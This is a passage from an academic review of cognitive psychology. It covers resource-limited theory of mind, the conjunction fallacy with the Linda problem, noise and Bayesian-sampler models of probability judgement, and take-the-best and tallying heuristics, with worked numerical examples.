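Two guesses might be all that people can manage. A *resource-rational* account goes further and identifies the strategy that would work best for a reasoner with limited capacity. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, applied this idea to false beliefs. They argue that it is often best to record which facts another person also knows, without recording what that person believes. They call this a *factive* strategy, because it can represent others only as knowing a fact or not knowing it.

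In their model, someone hides an item in one of several boxes. The actor sees this with some probability, and the item may then move to a randomly chosen box without the actor noticing. The observer always knows where the item is and has to predict which box the actor will open. The observer can keep only a limited amount of information, measured in bits, about what happened. Quillien and Taylor-Davies calculated which information it should keep to predict best.

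The paper's main example has three boxes. The actor sees the item being hidden 20 per cent of the time, and the item is moved 5 per cent of the time. The actor has a false belief in only about 0.7 per cent of rounds, because a third of the random moves return the item to the same box. Recording whether the actor knows the item's location takes 0.70 bits on average, while recording which box the actor has in mind, if any, takes 1.04. With ten boxes, the first figure stays the same and the second rises to 1.39. These figures follow from the set-up, but the paper does not give them. The factive observer can record less because it uses its own knowledge of where the item is.

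The saving leads to a particular set of mistakes.

| What the actor saw | Prediction with high capacity | Prediction with low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The hiding, and the item stayed put | The item's box | The item's box, with less confidence |
| Nothing | Any box | Any box |
| The hiding, but the item later moved elsewhere | The original box | Almost any box |
| The hiding, but the item was later taken out and put back | The item's box | Almost any box |

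In the last row, the actor's belief is true. The factive observer stopped treating the actor as knowing the location when the item left the box, and does not resume when the item is put back. An observer with no capacity, which always leans towards the item's real location, does better in this case. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make the same mistake as the factive observer in experiments with this design, although they succeed when the actor knows where the item is. The model describes young children less well, because they tend to predict that a mistaken person will look in the item's actual location, while the low-capacity observer has only a slight bias in that direction.

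Observers with more capacity did not always record beliefs either. When items rarely moved, they recorded knowledge by default and added the content of a belief only when the belief was false or accidentally true. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that human adults may do the same, and point out that people judge whether someone knows something at least as fast as they judge whether that person believes it. If people had to work out the belief first and then check whether it was true, judging knowledge should take longer. Such a default would also fit Nasvytis and colleagues' finding that people consider beliefs only when a task has taught them to.

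The conclusion depends on the circumstances the researchers assumed. When actors often see the hiding and items often move, recording beliefs is the better strategy. The factive strategy also disappears if the observer has to spend capacity on learning where the item is. In the task, the observer only has to predict what the actor will do. Quillien and Taylor-Davies leave inferring goals and desires to future work, so their result does not show that ignoring beliefs is a good way to find out what someone wants.

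Simple models can also predict real people well. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, recorded people finding their way through six mazes under different kinds of uncertainty, such as not knowing which of four exits was the right one. They compared a full Bayesian model with a method that uses a simple model until it stops explaining the person's moves and then switches to another. The switching method took less computation and predicted the moves more accurately. On average, no shortcut can beat an exact calculation that uses the correct model and prior, so the full model, although it represented more mental states, must have contained some wrong assumption about these people.

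### Telling a shortcut from an approximation

These accounts make human shortcuts look compatible with Bayesian inference, perhaps too easily. The latest-move heuristic is a Bayesian model in which goals change at every step. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, report that both preschoolers and adults are biased towards attributing their own beliefs to others, and interpret this bias as a rational prior. Roth (2024), in *Robust, Efficient, Dynamic Theory of Mind*, counts stereotypes among the heuristics that people use to understand each other, but a stereotype could also be written as a prior about a group. Errors in explicit probability judgements could be explained in the same way. If researchers can choose a prior or a penalty for mental effort after seeing people's answers, they can make almost any pattern of answers look like good reasoning.

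A researcher can avoid this by fixing the prior and the cost first and then changing the situation, for example by giving people more time or a larger reward for accuracy. Suppose the evidence gives one of two goals a probability of 0.7, and an observer imagines goals in proportion to their probabilities and chooses the most frequent. With one sample, the observer picks the likelier goal 70 per cent of the time, with five samples 84 per cent, and with 25 samples 98 per cent. Errors from too few samples should therefore shrink as people think for longer, whereas an observer who looks only at the latest move will make the same errors however long they think.

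Researchers could also mention an explanation that the observer had not considered. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), an observer generates candidate accounts of what someone believes and accepts one that is coherent enough. Suppose such an observer has given an explanation a probability of 0.9, then hears of another that has the same prior probability and explains the behaviour equally well. Bayes' rule lowers the first explanation's probability to 0.47. If people understood the second explanation, had time to consider it and remained just as confident in the first, they would not be comparing probabilities.

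Belief neglect allows a more direct test, because people should neglect beliefs less when doing so leads to larger or more serious errors. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* makes the general point that people may avoid theory of mind when the effort outweighs the expected benefit. Suppose a friend is equally likely to prefer either café and walks to the far one. As before, people go to the café that suits their tastes and beliefs 90 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores beliefs gives a preference for the far café a probability of 0.90. If 5 per cent of people wrongly think that the near café is closed, the correct answer is 0.87, so neglecting beliefs causes only a small error. If half of them think so, the correct answer is 0.64. Observers who save effort sensibly should start to consider beliefs as false beliefs become common and accuracy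 about the friend's tastes becomes valuable. If observers knew how common false beliefs were, had shown in training that they could take beliefs into account, and still answered 0.90 when paid to be accurate, their shortcut would not be an approximation to Bayesian inference.

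## The conjunction fallacy and probabilistic models of human judgement

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge that two statements are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Their probabilities are then inconsistent, whereas an observer who ignores other people's beliefs may still hold consistent ones. The fallacy makes human judgement hard to model with probabilities. It also matters for inferring traits, because observers' models usually assume that the actor's beliefs are consistent.

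### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

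Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist much more than a typical bank teller, so calling her a feminist bank teller improves the match. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

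They then tried several ways of helping people to see the mistake.

| Version of the question | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

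Physicians made this error too, despite their expert knowledge. When they ranked the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and in similar problems, they judged an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one 91 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does, and its chance of appearing is about one in twelve, compared with about one in eight for the shorter one. Yet 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, whose mix of colours is closer to the die's.

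### Why no prior can produce the error

Let B stand for "Linda is a bank teller" and A for "Linda is a feminist". A person with consistent beliefs divides the probability of B between two possibilities:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(B). Learning about Linda's past does not change this, because Bayes' rule reweights the two possibilities but P(B) is still the sum of their probabilities.

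Suppose 20 per cent of bank tellers are active feminists, and the description of Linda is 16 times as probable for a feminist bank teller as for any other. After reading it, a person should assign a probability of 0.8 to Linda being a feminist if she is a bank teller. If the probability that she is a bank teller, P(B), is then 0.05, the probability that she is both, P(A and B), is 0.04. A stronger stereotype, which made the description 100 times as probable, would raise P(A and B) to 0.048, but no stereotype could raise it above 0.05.

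A model that reproduces the error must therefore change its assumptions about how people reason as well as what they believe at the start. People may instead be judging how probable the description would be if each statement were true. With the same numbers, the description is four times as probable for a feminist bank teller as for bank tellers in general, so choosing the feminist bank teller would be correct. Tversky and Kahneman thought this reading was somewhat plausible for Linda but that it could not explain a similar error about tennis. They asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final. Seventy-two per cent thought it more likely that he would lose the first set and win the match than that he would lose the first set. Judging how probable it was that Borg would reach the final, given what happened in it, would make no sense.

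### Wording and frequencies

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the Linda problem may show a misunderstanding rather than a failure of reasoning. In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and listeners have to work out which meaning the speaker intends. He and Ralph Hertwig also argued that people reason better about how often things happen than about the probability of a single event. If so, people should stop making the error when asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

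Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for frequencies reduces the conjunction fallacy. They asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, and counted how many gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

| What students estimated | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
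| Percentages, including the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The drop from 65 to 25 per cent supports Gigerenzer's point about frequencies. But the questions about percentages did not use the word "probable", so the word's ambiguity cannot explain why most students got them wrong. The physicians had not misread their question either, since 60 of the 62 asked said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have, not the only one.

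Later experiments found similar results. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, report that asking about frequencies typically reduces the error rate to between 20 and 40 per cent. Asking people to bet, or adding the option of a bank teller who is not a feminist, reduces it to between 10 and 50 per cent. The wording explains much of the 85 per cent, but a reliable error remains. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a commentary on the debate, agrees with Gigerenzer that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses, but is much less sympathetic to his attempt to overturn the findings.

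### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts proposed that people follow probability theory but have unreliable memories. In their model, a person judges how probable an event is by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person has a small probability d of misreading each episode, and so counting an event that happened as absent or one that did not happen as present.

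If the event occurred in a proportion p of the episodes, the person correctly counts (1 − d)p of them and wrongly counts d(1 − p) of the others. The average estimate is therefore

(1 − 2d)p + d

which is too high for rare events and too low for common ones. With d = 0.1, the average estimates for Linda are 0.140 for bank teller and 0.132 for feminist bank teller. They are in the right order, but so close together that random misreadings will often reverse them. If the person consults 100 episodes, the estimate for feminist bank teller will be the higher one about 38 per cent of the time. If the true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.1 instead, this would practically never happen. People do commit the fallacy more often when the two probabilities are likely to be close.

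The strongest evidence for this account comes from errors that cancel out. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the true probability that Linda is a feminist is 0.70, and the probability that she is a feminist, a bank teller or both is 0.71. With d = 0.1, the four average estimates are 0.660, 0.140, 0.132 and 0.668. Each is wrong, but the sum is still zero. When Costello and Watts asked people for all four kinds of estimate, the individual estimates were biased, but the sums were on average very close to zero. They argue that there is no reason to expect a collection of heuristics to produce biases that balance so exactly. This result is evidence against Tversky and Kahneman, who had rejected the idea that people have consistent beliefs disturbed by error.

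Costello and Watts also point out that people commit the fallacy when representativeness cannot apply, for example in questions about imaginary aliens for whom they have no stereotypes.

However, their simple model cannot produce the error more than half of the time, because the average estimate is never higher for the conjunction than for the single event. They think the wording inflated the rates above 80 per cent. That explanation is harder to apply to the die problem, where 65 per cent of people chose the worse bet with real money at stake. In later work, Costello and Watts allowed more misreading for conjunctions than for single events. If d rises to one in six for feminist bank teller, the average estimate rises to 0.193, and with 100 episodes the error occurs about 84 per cent of the time.

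### A prior on every answer

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derived almost the same estimates without assuming any misreading. In their model, a person remembers or imagines N examples and counts the number S in which the event happens. Reporting S/N would be rash when N is small. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut shy, which hit, would conclude that every throw hits. The person therefore combines the count with a prior that favours neither extreme, and reports

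(S + β) / (N + 2β)

Here β is the strength of the prior and has nothing to do with the β of softmax choice. It works as if the person had already seen the event happen β times and fail to happen β times. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds. On average, S is Np, so the average estimate is

Np / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β)

This equals the noise formula if d = β/(N + 2β). With β = 1 and eight samples, d is 0.1, as in the example above. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because they have to check each sample for two things. With fewer samples, the prior pulls the estimate closer to a half.

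| Statement | True probability | Average estimate, N = 8 | Average estimate, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.04 | 0.132 | 0.193 |

If the person draws the same number of samples for both statements, the averages stay in the right order. If the person draws eight samples for "bank teller" but only four for "feminist bank teller", the averages are 0.140 and 0.193, and the fallacy appears.

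A prior seems to have produced the error after all, but only because the person applies it separately to each question. Someone who starts with probability one half for "bank teller" and one half for "feminist bank teller" believes that every bank teller is a feminist, and will contradict this when asked about bank tellers who are not. Zhu and colleagues note that a consistent prior, spread over the four combinations of job and politics, would remove the error on average if the number of samples were the same. In the example, it would give 0.082 for feminist bank teller instead of 0.132. They suggest that people use the same prior for every question because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or a conjunction. This still makes estimates more accurate than raw proportions if β is roughly right, but it also makes them inconsistent with each other.

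### Icy and frosty days

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty and 8 per cent are both, so a frosty day has a 0.8 probability of being icy. In the noise model, a person picks out the days remembered as frosty and counts how many of them seem icy. With d = 0.1, half of the days remembered as frosty were not frosty, and the average estimate falls to about 0.43. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and adjusts the result as usual, which gives 0.74.

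Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people for such estimates about the weather in England. They combined the estimates in four ways, each of which should average exactly zero under the noise model. Under the Bayesian sampler, the averages should be positive for rare events that go together, such as icy and frosty weather, and negative for common ones, such as normal and typical weather. All four were positive for icy and frosty, and three of the four were negative for normal and typical.

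A second experiment, with 84 people, used less closely related events, such as cold and rainy weather. The same combinations were then close to zero. This fits both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, which predicted very small values.

| | Icy and frosty, normal and typical | Cold and rainy, windy and cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| People whose average answers the Bayesian sampler fitted best | 40 of 59 | 52 of 84 |
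| Fit to individual answers, few samples allowed | Bayesian sampler better | Bayesian sampler better |
| Fit to individual answers, many samples allowed | No clear difference | Noise model better |

These experiments mainly show that people do not estimate conditional probabilities by the method that Costello and Watts assumed. They do not settle whether noise or a prior distorts people's estimates. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a noisy memory could also imagine only frosty days, and that a noise model of this kind would predict the same averages as their own model.

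Neither experiment explains why people do worse when they choose between two statements than when they estimate each one's probability. Reusing the same samples for both statements should be easy and would prevent the error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples and draw more samples when they have to give a number.

### Samples that resemble each other

People asked to name animals tend to name similar ones in a row. Newer models therefore drop the assumption that each sample is independent of the one before. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* keeps the earlier model's predictions about probability judgements and extends the approach to choices, confidence and response times. *The samplr package* provides software for comparing several sampling methods with human answers on these measures.

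The starting point of the sampling can explain an error that noise alone cannot. People's estimates of the probability of death from natural causes change when the question lists examples. Common examples, such as heart attacks, raise the estimate by helping people think of more cases. Rare examples lower it because people start with cases from which it is hard to think of others.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* also discusses *quantum probability models*, which use the mathematics of quantum theory but do not assume that the brain is a quantum computer. In these models, considering one question can change the answer to the next, so they easily explain why the order of questions matters. The original Bayesian sampler predicts no order effects, but a version that reuses or correlates its samples might.

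### Take-the-best and tallying

Other heuristics concern choices between options. Suppose a visitor must choose between two unfamiliar cafés. The first has a guidebook's recommendation, while the second has better online reviews and a shorter queue. In the past, the café with the recommendation was the better one 80 per cent of the time, the one with better reviews 70 per cent, and the one with the shorter queue 60 per cent. These percentages are the cues' *validities*.

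A visitor who uses *take-the-best* checks the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that distinguishes the options. Here that cue is the recommendation, so this visitor goes to the first café without considering the queue. A visitor who uses *tallying* counts the cues in favour of each café and goes to the second, which has two to the first café's one. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses both rules as standard theories of choice, along with a rule that adds up all the weighted cues.

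Both heuristics ignore information, yet they sometimes predict better than linear regression, which uses all of it. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, re-analysed a set of house prices and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression when each method was trained on 20 comparisons, but worse when each was trained on 100. With little data, regression fits chance patterns in the sample that do not hold in new data.

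Parpart and colleagues proved that both rules are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. For tallying, they assume the person knows which direction each cue points, for instance that a recommendation never counts against a café. The prior for each cue's weight is half of a bell curve that starts at zero and has width η. If η is large, the person learns the weights from experience, much as regression does. As η shrinks towards zero, the person becomes so sure that all the weights are tiny that experience hardly changes them. The expected weights all approach about 0.8η, so every cue counts equally, as in tallying.

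Take-the-best needs a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap. Regression allows for this overlap; for example, good reviews and a recommendation may both reflect the same excellent coffee. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on how well it predicts by itself. The person then follows the cue with the strongest signal, which is the most valid one that distinguishes the options. If the person instead counts how many cues favour each option, the same prior produces tallying. Which heuristic someone uses therefore depends on both the prior and this final step.

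People between the extremes have firm expectations but still learn from data. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 datasets, which researchers had previously used to demonstrate the power of heuristics. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics work because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the world, and that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. However, their comparison does not account for the effort of using the information that heuristics ignore, and the datasets contain facts such as house prices, not people's choices. The study leaves open whether people use the heuristics or something closer to the intermediate models.

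*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) applies the idea by pulling regression weights towards a heuristic's answer instead of towards zero, so enough data can still overrule the heuristic. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives the same two rules from active inference, a theory in which people act to reduce their uncertainty and to get what they want. If people are unsure how reliable the cues are, the best strategy in this model is to consider them in order of validity and stop early. This strategy matches take-the-best under certain conditions on the validities, with no mismatches in 26,696 simulated comparisons, and matches tallying when all cues are equally valid.

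### Can such models explain anything?

Probabilistic models can account for the conjunction fallacy, a violation of probability theory, by including noise, a prior and a sample size. It is unclear what judgements such flexible models could not explain. Jones and Love, who later helped derive heuristics from priors, argued in 2011 that Bayesian models have too few constraints when they consider only what would be rational and ignore how the mind works. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals after the fact to fit almost any result.

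One of their examples concerns the speed of moving objects, which often seem slower when they are hard to see. A Bayesian model explained this with a prior that most things move slowly. Other experiments then found that fast objects can seem faster when they are hard to see, and supporters of the model replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit those results too. Another example comes from football. Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they usually dive early. One analysis called this optimal, because a goalkeeper who dives feels less bad about conceding a goal. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the same approach would have called that optimal as well. (Armstrong and Mindermann's proof makes the general point that some goal can justify any behaviour.)

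Defenders reply that Bayesian modelling is a framework, like the study of neural networks, and that experiments can refute a particular model but not the framework. As Bowers and Davis acknowledge, many researchers also use Bayesian models only as a standard of good performance, without claiming that the mind does the same calculations. These replies are reasonable, but they leave open whether each model makes predictions that experiments could refute.

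In the Bayesian sampler, whether the combinations of weather estimates come out positive or negative depends on how common and how closely related the events are, and no choice of β or N can reverse the predicted sign. The prior can also be measured independently. Zhu and colleagues estimated how often English speakers describe different levels of probability, and found that a β of 0.27 fitted best. With that value, a d of 0.1 would mean that people draw only about two samples, which other experiments could test.

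The charge is more convincing for the conjunction fallacy itself. In the examples above, increasing d for conjunctions from 0.1 to one in six raises the predicted error rate from 38 to 84 per cent, so a researcher who can choose d freely can fit nearly any rate in between. People's estimates of conjunctions do vary more than their estimates of single events, which is some independent evidence for the adjustment. Inferring the number of samples from that variation, and then predicting how often each person commits the fallacy, would be a stronger test than a high completeness score.

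### Inferring the traits of people who reason this way

An observer who assumes consistent beliefs and softmax choice would badly misread the students who bet on the die. The shorter sequence is always more likely to come up, so softmax can never predict that more students will choose the longer one. The observer's closest explanation is that the students chose at random. But only 2 per cent of them chose the third available sequence, and random choice would have produced about 33 per cent.

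To do better, the observer needs a hypothesis for each process and a likelihood for the behaviour it produces. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, provide such a likelihood for take-the-best, in a form that can serve as part of a larger model. The likelihood has to allow for slips. Suppose a visitor makes ten choices in which take-the-best and tallying disagree, and follows take-the-best in nine of them. If the observer assumes that people never slip, these choices rule out both rules. If the observer instead assumes a 10 per cent chance of a slip on each choice under either rule, the odds of take-the-best over tallying rise by a factor of about 43 million.

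The observer also needs a prior over the person's own prior and sample size, and data that can separate the two, such as repeated estimates of the same event. A person with a β of 1 and eight samples gives the same average estimates as a person with a β of 0.5 and four samples, but the second person's estimates vary more. For an event with a true probability of one half, the standard deviation would be 0.14 for the first person and 0.20 for the second.

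Manski's advice to ask people what they expect also needs a correction. Suppose the friend who walked past the near café says the chance that it is closed is 14 per cent and the chance that it is closed for repairs is 19.3 per cent. An observer who assumes consistent beliefs gives these answers a probability of zero, but one who knows that the friend draws eight samples for single events and four for conjunctions, with a β of 1, can infer beliefs of about 5 and 4 per cent.

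The friend's other answers can help measure the distortion. If three cafés are the only candidates for the busiest in town, the friend's probabilities for them should add up to 1. In both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, they add up to 1 + d on average, so an average total of 1.1 over many such questions would suggest that d is 0.1.
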